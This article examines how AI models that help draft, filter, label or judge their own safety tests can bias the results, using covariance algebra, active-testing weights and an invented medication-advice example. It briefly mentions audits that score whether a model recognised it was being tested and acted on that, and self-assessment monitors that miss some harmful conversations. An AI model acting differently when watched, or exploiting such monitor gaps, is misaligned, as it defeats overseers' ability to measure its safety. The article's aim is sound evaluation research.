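# When a Model Helps Write Its Own Safety Tests: Circularity, Measured Bias and Corrections

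## How models come to draft, filter and grade their own tests

A safety evaluation tests how readily an AI model causes or contributes to harm. Testers give the model a set of inputs, usually written requests or short staged situations, and check each response against a standard for safe responses. The models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies and computer code and, increasingly, to carry out multi-step tasks. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the decisions that depend on the results: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should work on.

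Building a safety test takes a lot of labour, and developers now give much of it to language models. Sometimes the model that drafts or grades the test is the model being tested, an older version of it, or a related model from the same company. A model that fails on a certain kind of request may also fail to propose that kind of request when it writes the test, and the test will then make the model look safer than it is.

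### Safety and capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve an equation or explain how two drugs interact. A safety evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it could respond harmfully. Anthropic defines this as measuring whether the response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Even a well-meant request can lead to harm. For example, a bad answer to someone asking for the right dose of a drug could put them in hospital.

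Definitions of AI safety vary between evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an independent testing company's safety ranking, defines it narrowly as how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy centre at Georgetown University, also includes whether a model is able to perform an undesirable task at all. Safety and capability are also hard to separate in practice. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. A model can also fail a safety test because it lacks knowledge, for example by recommending a dose it doesn't know is dangerous.

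A model can fail by complying when it should not, or by refusing or hedging when it should help. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for outside researchers, calls for tests that measure both. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives an example of why this matters. Some of the company's models had scored 0, meaning no bias, on a test of social stereotypes. Staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

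### From a list of harms to a score

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat model, the *target model*, and wants to know how often it gives unsafe advice about medicines. (The developer, the test and its numbers are invented.) The model handles textbook dangers well, such as taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, but handles hidden ingredients badly. When a user who already takes paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) asks about a branded cold remedy that also contains it, the model replies that the two are fine together, even though the combined dose can damage the liver.

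Writing a safety test starts with a list of harms to cover. For a test of medication advice, pharmacists could write the list, or the developer could ask the target model how such advice goes wrong. The model would probably return sensible items such as overdose, dangerous combinations, children's doses and pregnancy. If the list omits duplicate ingredients, the test may never cover them, because all the later steps are based on the list.

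The next step is to write the prompts, and the model that drafts them is the *generator*. Commercial tools already automate this step. Aymara AI, the tool behind *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), turns a developer's written policy, for instance a ban on promoting unverified information, into test prompts, such as a message from a user who has heard that vaccines cause autism. For the medication test, a generator closely related to the target model might write hundreds of questions about famous drug interactions and hardly any about cold remedies. The *test distribution* is the mix of inputs left after drafting and filtering. The *deployment distribution* is the mix that the model receives in real use, including how often each kind occurs, and in winter it contains many questions about cold remedies. A *blind spot* is a kind of input on which a model fails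 and which it also tends not to propose, recognise or flag.

Each prompt then needs a label that states what a safe response does. For the cold-remedy question, the reply must warn about the double dose. A labelling model with the same gap in its knowledge of pharmacology would write that no warning is needed, and a correct warning could then count against the target model as needless alarm. A label can also be a detailed rubric. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a model called Hy3 writes one for each prompt, and a response counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one of the rubric's danger items and no exemption applies.

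Drafts include duplicates, muddled questions and harmless prompts, so a *filter*, which may be a model or a simple rule, decides which cases to keep. A filter that shares the target model's blind spot would class the cold-remedy question as harmless and drop it. Some builders instead keep only the cases that a chosen model, called the *adversary model*, gets wrong. The term also covers a model that human writers try to fool. Such a test is deliberately difficult for the adversary model, so a model's role in building a test can make that model look worse as well as better.

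Then the target model takes the test. If the test is a longer conversation rather than a single question, another model can play the user. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI system card (a developer's published safety report on a model), includes mental health tests with simulated adversarial users and lists them separately from performance on cases that real users flagged. In the medication test, a simulated patient might list every ingredient in the cold remedy. Few real patients would do that, and it would give the target model the one fact it lacked.

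Last, a model called the *judge* marks each response safe or unsafe. One set of judge instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has the judge answer "yes" if the response gives harmful, actionable help with a harmful request, and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. That wording suits a request for a weapon but fits the medication test poorly, because the user's request is innocent and the danger lies in a fact that the judge may not have either. The *measured failure rate* is the share of test cases on which the judge marks the target model's response unsafe.

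A dangerous reply about cold remedies shows up in that figure only if the generator proposes the question, the label is right, the filter keeps the case and the judge catches the error. Unrelated models would make mistakes at these steps too, but those mistakes may have little to do with where the target model fails. Models related to the target are more prone to *correlated errors*, the tendency of two models, or of one model in two roles, to be wrong on the same cases. They would therefore tend to miss the cases that the target model gets wrong.

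### Why developers do it anyway

Human-made tests are slow and expensive. The stereotype test in the episode above took eight people six months, roughly two person-years of work in all. A company that hires crowdworkers to provoke a model must also build the interfaces, write the instructions and expose people to harmful output. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could generate multiple-choice evaluations in minutes. Perez and colleagues had already used an internal model, Claude-0.5, to write evaluations in 2022, and *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* later attributed much of the difference between those questions and human ones to that early generator. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) produced tests of four complex behaviours in a few days.

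Tests also need many items to give statistically reliable results, which is another reason to have a model write them. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test and at least 100 for complex conversations. A team of pharmacists could write a thousand questions, but would not want to do so for every release. Anthropic's general guide for software developers goes further and recommends volume over quality, on the grounds that many automatically graded questions are better than a few graded by hand. Privacy is a further reason to use a model. Anthropic's programming cookbook suggests that developers who are not allowed to test on real user data have Claude make up the cases.

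Tests also become saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that their scores barely differ. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* entry, in a Stanford database of measurements, marks a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms as saturated and holds results on 81 models. Replacing such a set by hand every few months is dispiriting, and a generator can do it overnight.

Some material is beyond annotators hired by the hour. Anthropic found that testing for national security risks requires subject experts and, in some cases, people with security clearances. Records of model behaviour have also grown harder to read. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states to review each transcript. A judge model then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the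 situation as a test and acted on that. Crowdworkers probably could not do this kind of review.

The model that has just replied can judge a conversation with the least extra computation, because it has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this method to monitor live use rather than for testing. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve as the models do. These figures are good, but they measure agreement with another automated classifier, and they don't show whether the missed conversations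 are random or share some feature that the model fails to detect, which would be a blind spot.

Developers know about the circularity. Anthropic's 2023 article compared model-generated evaluations to a snake eating its own tail, and warned that they may inherit a model's social biases and fabrications in ways that are hard to disentangle. The wellbeing guidance lists "Circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or related models, among the common faults of evaluations. The practice has spread faster than evidence of how much harm it does. *AICompanionBench* (2026) found that earlier studies of model judges in safety work typically used a single model, and did so to show that some method worked rather than to check the judge's reliability.

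### Degrees of closeness

The model that drafts, filters or judges the tests can be more or less closely related to the target model, and the worry should shrink as the relationship becomes more distant. The closest case is the target model itself. An earlier version of the target is the next closest, and it is a natural choice for a developer who has the old version in service while the new one is still in training. Another member of the same *model family* (models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry) is more distant, and unrelated models from other developers are the most distant.

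Real tests mix these arrangements. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the prompts. Two of the eleven target models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, belong to the next generation of the same family, and the other nine have no family tie to DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge was Hy3, which shares its name with none of the targets.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that bias weakens as the models involved become less closely related. The researchers had large models write replies to 30,000 prompts, trained small "student" models on the replies, and then had the large models judge the students against each other. Judges tended to favour students that had learned from their own output. The researchers measured this bias as how far a student's win rate under the related judge exceeded the average of its win rates under the related and unrelated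 judges. In the comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5, the excess was 23.6% when the same model judged the students and wrote the training replies. It was 19.3% when one model had inherited from the other, 8.9% for close members of a model family and 2.8% for more distant ones. In the comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the excess was close to zero. The study tested how models judge answers, not how they draft safety tests, so it supports the ordering of the degrees of relatedness better than any particular effect size.

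Li and colleagues count a model as another's heir if its developer trained it on the other model's output, even if a different developer made that model. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so two models that look unrelated may have a lot in common.

### Three claims to test

The worry about self-made tests breaks down into three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The tests that a model helps to make omit its weak points, or mislabel them.
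2. The omission raises the model's safety score.
3. The effect is large enough to change a decision, such as whether to release the model.

Checking the omission requires an *independent sample*, a set of cases drawn and labelled without the target model or its family. For the medication test, these could be real pharmacy helpline questions labelled by pharmacists. Suppose 5% of them involve a hidden ingredient, and the target model fails on 30% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its failure rate in real use is then about 2%. If only 1% of the cases in the self-made test involve a hidden ingredient, the measured failure rate is about 0.8%.

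A lower failure rate on the self-made test does not by itself show that the model benefited from helping to make it, because the test may just be easy. In that case, other developers' models will also score better on it. *Self-bias* is how much better a model scores on a test it helped to make than on an independent one, relative to other models. A buyer choosing between two models should care mostly about self-bias, because an error that improves both scores equally doesn't change their ranking. A developer with a fixed limit for release has to consider the whole gap between the two tests, whatever its cause. If the limit is a failure rate of 1%, the medication model passes a test it should have failed, but if the limit is 3%, the same omission doesn't affect the result.

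## Why a self-made test can overstate or understate safety

In the medication example, a test with too few questions about cold remedies made a model look safer than it was, and a test with too many would have made it look less safe. A little algebra explains both errors, and also why some badly unrepresentative tests still give the right answer.

### The error as a covariance

Let f(x) be the probability that the target model fails on input x. We use a probability because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Let p(x) be the share of x in the deployment distribution and q(x) its share in the test distribution. The true failure rate is the average of f over real use, written E_p[f]. With a perfect judge and a large test, the measured failure rate is the average of f over the test, E_q[f].

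Now let w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the weight that the test gives to an input relative to real use. An input with a weight of 2 is twice as common in the test as in use, and one with a weight of 0.1 is ten times rarer. Averaged over real use, the weights come to 1, because the shares in the test must add up to 1:

E_p[w] = Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The same substitution turns the test average into an average over real use:

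E_q[f] = Σ q(x) · f(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · f(x) = E_p[w·f]

The error of the test is the measured rate minus the true rate. Multiplying the true rate by E_p[w], which is 1, changes nothing, so:

E_q[f] − E_p[f] = E_p[w·f] − E_p[w] · E_p[f] = Cov_p(w, f)

The middle expression is the definition of covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. (The derivation assumes that every input in the test turns up in real use at least occasionally. Staged situations that no user would ever create need separate treatment.)

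A positive covariance means that the test includes too many inputs where the model fails, so the measured failure rate is too high. A negative covariance means that it includes too few, so the model looks safer than it is. If the covariance is zero, the measured rate is right even if the mix of cases is unusual. For example, a medication test could devote half its questions to pregnancy without biasing the estimate, as long as the model fails on those questions about as often as on the rest. But a generator that shares the target model's blind spots could easily distort the mix in a way that is correlated with the model's failures.

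Survey statisticians have long known this identity, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. In Meng's version, the error of a sample average equals the covariance between the quantity of interest and a marker for being in the sample, divided by the share of the population sampled. Meng applied it to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Meng warns that more data can make people surer of a wrong answer. By Meng's calculation, that correlation would make answers from 2.3 million people no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

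The number of cases doesn't appear in the covariance for a safety test either, so generating 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 reduces the random error but not the bias. Anthropic's advice to prefer volume over quality therefore doesn't correct the bias in a test whose generator steers away from the model's weak points.

### An example with two kinds of request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the requests a model receives are ordinary and it fails on 1% of those. The other 5% fall in a blind spot, where it fails 40% of the time. Its true failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

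The model then drafts its own test, and only 0.5% of the cases fall in the blind spot, a tenth of the blind spot's share of real use. The measured failure rate is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 40%, or about 1.2%. With only two kinds of request, the covariance reduces to the product of two differences: the blind spot's share of the test minus its share of real use, and its failure rate minus the failure rate elsewhere. Here that is (0.5% − 5%) × (40% − 1%), or about −1.75 percentage points.

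When a developer builds a test by searching for prompts that break the model, the test understates the model's safety. If half of the final test lies in the blind spot, the measured failure rate is 20.5%, about seven times the true rate.

The judge can add an error that the covariance doesn't include. Meng stresses that the identity applies only where the recorded values can be trusted, and a judge that passes unsafe responses breaks that condition. The total error is then the covariance plus the judge's average error on the test cases. The table shows what happens if the judge misses half of the failures in the blind spot.

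| Blind-spot share of the test | Measured rate, perfect judge | Measured rate, judge misses half of blind-spot failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (self-drafted) | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 5% (same as real use) | 2.95% | 1.95% |
| 50% (hunting for failures) | 20.5% | 10.5% |

On the self-drafted test, the poor judge lowers the measured failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points, because the test contains so few failures for it to miss. A developer who replaced the judge but kept the questions would see the rate rise from 1.1% to 1.2%, and might decide that the old judge had been fine. With new questions and the old judge, the rate would be 1.95%, still a third too low.

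The covariance depends on both the model and the test, so the same test can be fair to one model and unfair to another. A rival that fails on 2.95% of every kind of request would be as safe in use as the first model. But the first model would look more than twice as safe as the rival on the self-drafted test, and seven times worse on the failure-hunting test. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would confidently but wrongly conclude that one model is safer.

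### Filtering by the model's own responses

Filtering the draft prompts can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, even if the drafts perfectly represent real use. Suppose a developer runs each draft through the target model and keeps only the prompts it refused, because they assume a refusal confirms that the prompt was harmful. If the developer then scores those same responses, the failure rate is zero, however many harmful prompts the model answered. Keeping only the prompts on which the model failed gives a rate of 100%.

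Running the model again on the kept prompts may give less extreme results, depending on how the failures are spread. In the example above, the 40% failure rate in the blind spot could mean that the model always fails on two prompts in five and never on the other three. If it is equally consistent on ordinary prompts, one pass of the filter sorts them all perfectly, and the new failure rate is still zero for a test built from refusals and 100% for one built from failures. But the 40% could also mean that the model fails on each blind-spot prompt 40% of the time. Many of these prompts then pass a filter for refusals by chance. If the model also fails on each ordinary prompt 1% of the time, the new failure rate is 2.2% for a test built from single refusals and 27.4% for one built from single failures. Stricter filtering moves these rates further apart. Requiring ten refusals in a row lowers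 the first to 1.0%, because almost no blind-spot prompts remain.

Real prompts fail intermittently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled 100 responses for each configuration and found failures when the prompt and settings were held fixed. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's word choice. A prompt that fails on one run in ten will pass a single-run filter nine times out of ten, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

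Often a different model, such as an older version of the target, does the filtering. Let g(x) be that model's chance of failing on x. If the developer keeps the prompts that it fails on, each prompt's weight is proportional to g, and the error of the test becomes Cov_p(g, f)/E_p[g]. If the two models' failures are uncorrelated across prompts, the covariance is zero and the filter doesn't distort the target's score. The more their failures overlap, the worse the target looks. If the developer instead keeps the prompts that the filtering model handled safely, the sign reverses and the target looks safer than it is.

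A developer who knows each test case's chance of selection can weight the results to better reflect real use. But the method in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) requires every case to have some chance of selection, so it cannot correct for kinds of questions that the generator never writes.

### When the answer key repeats the mistake

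A model that labels its own test cases can put its misconceptions into the answer key. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this raises scores on average. The proof considers T models and assumes that each gives its possible answers to a question with the same probabilities whether it is labelling the question or taking the test. If model i gives answer y with probability a_i(y), it agrees with its own label with probability Σ a_i(y)² and with model j's label with probability Σ a_i(y) · a_j(y), where both sums run over the possible answers.

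The proof compares the average agreement when models label for themselves with the average over every pairing of labeller and test-taker. The difference works out as:

(1/2T²) · Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y (a_i(y) − a_j(y))²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so on average models do at least as well on their own labels as on each other's. They do better unless they all give the same answers.

Someone taking paracetamol needs a warning about a cold remedy that also contains it. Suppose that, when asked whether to warn them, model A answers "no warning" 90% of the time and model B answers "warning" 90% of the time. Each model's answers match its own labels 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and the other's labels 18% of the time. Model A therefore scores 82% on the test it labelled, even though 90% of its answers are wrong.

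Model B also scores 82% on its own labels, which is below the 90% it should score. This can happen because the proof covers only agreement between answers and labels, not whether either is correct. Self-labelling raises a model's score most where the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might in a blind spot, and can slightly lower the score of a model that is usually right. A model can also agree more with another labeller than with itself. For example, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time agrees with itself 52% of the time, but agrees 60% of the time with a labeller that always gives the first answer.

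Programming makes it possible to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the questions. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models wrote programs and then test cases for them. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct reference program supplied the expected outputs, pass rates were up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the model also wrote the expected outputs, pass rates were up to 40% higher. These figures are maximums, and the self-written tests still caught some errors, but they suggest that letting a model write its own answer key can distort the results more than a poor choice of questions. Yuan and colleagues also found that wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias in their experiments.

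If a model writes a wrong label for a test question but later answers the question correctly, the test counts the correct answer as a failure. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a matching question. For the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When later asked that question, it correctly answered 77, which a test that kept 488 as the label would mark wrong. Claude Opus correctly answered 33% of its own faulty numerical questions. Labelling errors can therefore also make a model look worse, and a developer can't tell whether they raise or lower its score without checking the labels.

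### What a clean result allows a developer to claim

Suppose the model passes all 1,000 cases in its test. If its failure rate on the test distribution is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − r)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happens.

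The limit of 0.3% applies only to the test distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this with an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in a region that makes up nearly all of real use, but the test almost never samples it. In a milder case, a model never fails on ordinary requests but fails on 40% of blind-spot requests. It would pass every case in a test that leaves out the blind spot, however many cases there were. In real use it would fail 2% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.3% limit.

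Applying the limit to real use requires what Kaur calls a linking assumption. One option is to assume that every kind of input has at least a fraction c of its real share in the test. The true failure rate then can't exceed the test's rate divided by c. In the self-drafted test above, blind-spot cases have a tenth of their real share, so 1,000 inputs with no failures would support a limit of only about 3%. In the failure-hunting test, ordinary requests have a little over half their real share, so the same result would support a limit of about 0.6%. The failure-hunting test therefore gives much better assurance when it finds no failures, even though it exaggerates the failure rate when it finds some. But the developer has to know c, and nobody can estimate it for a kind of request that is missing from the list of harms.

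The assumption needs checking. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks imitate real attacks, which is their purpose.

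The 0.3% figure is also valid only if the cases are independent, but a generator asked for 1,000 prompts may write variations on a few dozen ideas. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 40 groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. This raises the upper limit to roughly 1%, although the correction is an approximation.

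Passing test cases alone would never be enough to establish safety against very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure, even if the tester knew the deployment distribution exactly.

### Can a model write what it fails on?

The example so far assumes that the model writes too few test cases about its own weak points. One argument for this assumption is that writing a hard case takes understanding that the model lacks. Similarly, a person who can't do long division will struggle to set a good exam on it.

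Language models don't follow that pattern reliably. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn to produce expert-looking material without the understanding a human would need to produce it. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate responses for 13 language tasks, and also pick the correct response from a list. On ten of the tasks, at least one of the models did better than humans at generating responses but worse at picking the correct one. The models also often gave wrong answers to questions about passages they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

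A model can therefore write questions that it can't handle. In the cold-remedy example, anyone can ask whether two medicines go together without knowing what is in them. The target model might well write that question by accident, but it would be less likely to choose it on purpose or label it as dangerous, because both require that knowledge. So the argument from inability is too strong when applied to drafting, though it retains some force for labelling and filtering.

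A model that can write hard cases also may not write them often. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, cite the paradox as a reason to think models could write challenging tests. They had GPT-4-Turbo produce new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The generated questions were often valid, but most of the five models they tested scored higher on them than on the human-written originals. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, scored 74.3 on the human-written questions about quantities and 90.9 on the generated ones.

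Asking a model directly for hard questions may not help much. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer, and larger models did no better. The task was awkward because a model that can supply the answer presumably knows it. Solutions exist, such as multiplying two primes and asking for digits of the factors, but no model found one. A model writing safety tests has an easier task, since it can write a risky request without knowing the ideal reply.

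These results come from old models. *UQ* (2025) tested models of increasing strength on 500 difficult questions and found that their ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them. A stronger model may therefore have smaller blind spots, because it could recognise dangers that it would still mishandle in its own replies. However, the models checked another model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that models get better at spotting their own mistakes.

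Developers can also train a generator to look for weak points. *Ask-E* (2026) measures this skill by scoring models on whether their questions match another model's level of ability. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) train a question-writing model by rewarding it for problems that a solver finds neither too easy nor too hard. They judge difficulty by how many of the solver's answers match its most common answer, which also stands in for the correct one. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, the problem looks easy, and the question-writer isn't rewarded for producing more like it.

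## What active learning shows about model-chosen samples

Machine-learning researchers have let models choose their own data for decades, mostly for training. In *active learning*, a model picks examples from a large unlabelled pool, and a person labels them. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the usual method, which is to label a few randomly chosen examples, train a model on them, get a label for the example whose predicted label is least certain, and repeat. The aim is to train a good model with fewer labels, since recordings and photographs are easy to collect but slow to label.

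*Active testing* applies the same idea to measuring a model that has finished training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 medication prompts but can pay pharmacists to check the target model's replies to only 100 of them. Another model could predict which replies are likely to be unsafe, so that the pharmacists check those. That model acts as a filter, but it also records how likely it was to pick each prompt. The developer can use this record to correct the distortion caused by the selection.

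### Why the plain average is wrong

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out that the cases a model is least sure about tend to be harder than average. The plain failure rate on those cases therefore overstates the model's overall failure rate, especially if the model is overconfident. Searching for prompts that break the model has the same effect, as it did in the earlier failure-hunting test. The automated system in *CART* (2026) returns in later rounds to the kinds of risk that looked promising earlier, and it found a higher failure rate than a fixed test did for every model with both results.

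Selection can also make a test too easy. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) simulated a simple classifier and drew samples at varying distances from the boundary between its two classes. Samples drawn far from the boundary contained only easy cases.

Choosing samples by uncertainty can miss a model's failures entirely. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with data in four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The learner has to choose a cut-off, classifying cases to the left as negative and cases to the right as positive. A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the first cut-off falls between them, in one of the small groups. The learner then requests labels only for cases near the cut-off, all of which are in that small group. It never requests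 labels from the other small group because it is "mistakenly confident" that those cases are negative. It ends up with an error rate of 5% however many more labels it requests, although another cut-off would give 2.5%.

Dasgupta describes a learner that avoids this problem. It keeps every cut-off that is still plausible given the labels so far, and requests a label for any case to which those cut-offs would give different labels. The overlooked group contains such cases, so the learner requests labels there. This suggests that several differing models would choose test cases better than one confident model.

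### Weights that remove the bias

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned this bias and neither corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues propose two corrections, which both give less weight to cases the selection method favoured.

Let the pool hold N prompts, of which the developer can check M. Let L be 1 for a prompt on which the target model fails and 0 for one that it handles safely. At step m, the selection method picks one of the remaining prompts, and q_m is the probability with which it picked that prompt. The "plain unbiased risk estimator", R_PURE, turns every pick into an estimate of the failure rate on the whole pool:

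a_m = L_m / (N · q_m) + (failures found in earlier steps) / N

R_PURE is the average of a_1 to a_M. Dividing by q_m cancels the effect of the selection. The method picks each remaining prompt n with probability q(n), and a picked prompt adds L_n / (N · q(n)), so its average contribution is L_n / N whatever the value of q(n). These average contributions sum to the remaining prompts' part of the pool's failure rate, and the second term of a_m adds the part from prompts already checked. Each a_m therefore equals the pool's failure rate on average, and so does R_PURE.

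R_PURE has an odd defect, which is that early picks count for more than late ones. If the developer checks 100 prompts out of 1,000 purely at random, the first has a weight of 1.099 and the last a weight of 0.901, for no good reason. The "levelled" version, R_LURE, fixes this. It is the average of v_m · L_m, where

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1)

At step m, N − m + 1 prompts remain, so under random selection q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the first pick was twice as likely as under random selection, its weight is 0.55, and if it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90. The weights approach 1 as M approaches N, and a developer who checks the whole pool gets the ordinary average.

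Farquhar and colleagues found that removing bias from the estimates doesn't always produce better models. When they trained models on actively chosen data, the weights improved a linear regression but left neural networks about the same or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that had partly cancelled each other out. A network fits its training data better than new data, which makes its errors look too small, while choosing hard examples makes them look too large. Testing a finished model on new cases involves no such overfitting, so they recommend using the weights there.

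### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of the 1,000 prompts look easy and 100 look risky. The target model fails on 18 of the easy prompts and 30 of the risky ones, so its failure rate across the whole pool is 4.8%. The pharmacists check 100 prompts, and the selection method determines how many come from each group.

A method that targets failures might pick 80 risky prompts and 20 easy ones. On average, 24 of the risky prompts and 0.4 of the easy ones will fail, for a raw failure rate of 24.4%. A method that avoids the model's weak point might pick 2 risky prompts and 98 easy ones, for a raw rate of 2.56%. The first rate is almost ten times the second, even though the model and the pool are the same.

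The developer can correct either result by weighting each group's measured failure rate by the group's share of the pool. Easy prompts make up 90% of the pool and risky ones 10%, so the estimate averages 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in both cases.

But the developer runs the test only once. When the test includes just two risky prompts, each stands for 50 in the pool. There is a 49% chance that neither fails, and the corrected estimate is then about 1.8%, which is far too low. If one fails, the estimate is about 6.8%, and if both fail, it is about 11.8%. The 1.8% estimate also looks more precise than it is, because the usual formula for the margin of error assigns no uncertainty to a group with no observed failures.

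The table shows how the mix of prompts affects the result. The last column is the standard deviation of the weighted rate over repeated tests.

| Risky prompts among the 100 checked | Average raw rate | Average weighted rate | Typical error of weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56% | 4.8% | 3.4 points |
| 10 (same share as the pool) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.9 points |
| 27 | 9.56% | 4.8% | 1.6 points |
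| 80 | 24.4% | 4.8% | 2.8 points |

The test with 80 risky prompts is also imprecise, because each of its 20 easy prompts stands for 45 others and one failure among them adds 4.5 points to the estimate. Even after the correction, both lopsided tests are less accurate than a random sample of 100, which has a typical error of 2.0 points. The best mix has 27 risky prompts, and a random sample would need about 150 checks to match it.

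### Which model should choose

Good selection depends on a good guess at where the target model fails. Farquhar and colleagues prove that picking cases in proportion to their loss gives an exact answer from any number of picks. In the example, this would mean picking only from the 48 failures. Each failure would have a 1/48 probability of being picked first, so a_1 would be 48/1,000, or exactly 4.8%, after one check. Nobody can do this, because it requires knowing the failures in advance.

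Kossen and colleagues approximate it with a second model, the *surrogate*, which predicts the correct answers. When measuring accuracy, they select each case with a chance proportional to the surrogate's estimated probability that the target's answer is wrong.

Using the target model as its own surrogate takes the least compute, but Kossen and colleagues generally advise against it. The surrogate's predictions then always match the target's, so selection depends entirely on the model's uncertainty, and its confident mistakes are very unlikely to be selected. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on only 250 images of clothing. Letting that network choose its own test cases gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, which is a simpler model and takes less compute, did better than any other surrogate they tried, and they attribute this to its making different mistakes.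 However, a network designed to give reliable estimates of its own uncertainty did beat random sampling when it chose its own test cases.

A good surrogate can save a lot of labelling. Kossen and colleagues used groups of separately trained networks as surrogates and needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used language models as both target and surrogate. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. Across four text-classification tasks, the error in the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam, the small model Gemma-3 4B worked particularly well as a surrogate for Llama models, which they see as a benefit of using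 a surrogate from a different model family.

Their method failed when Llama-2 70B chose the cases for its own test on sentences from film reviews, because some of the sentences were mislabelled. Of the 45 sentences on which the model appeared to do worst, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem went away once the researchers removed the 136 worst-scoring sentences. The smaller Llama-2 7B had worked well as a surrogate on the same data. A likely explanation is that the large model was sure of its answers to the mislabelled sentences and so rarely picked them, but each one it did pick got a huge weight. A blind spot, where the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, would cause the same problem.

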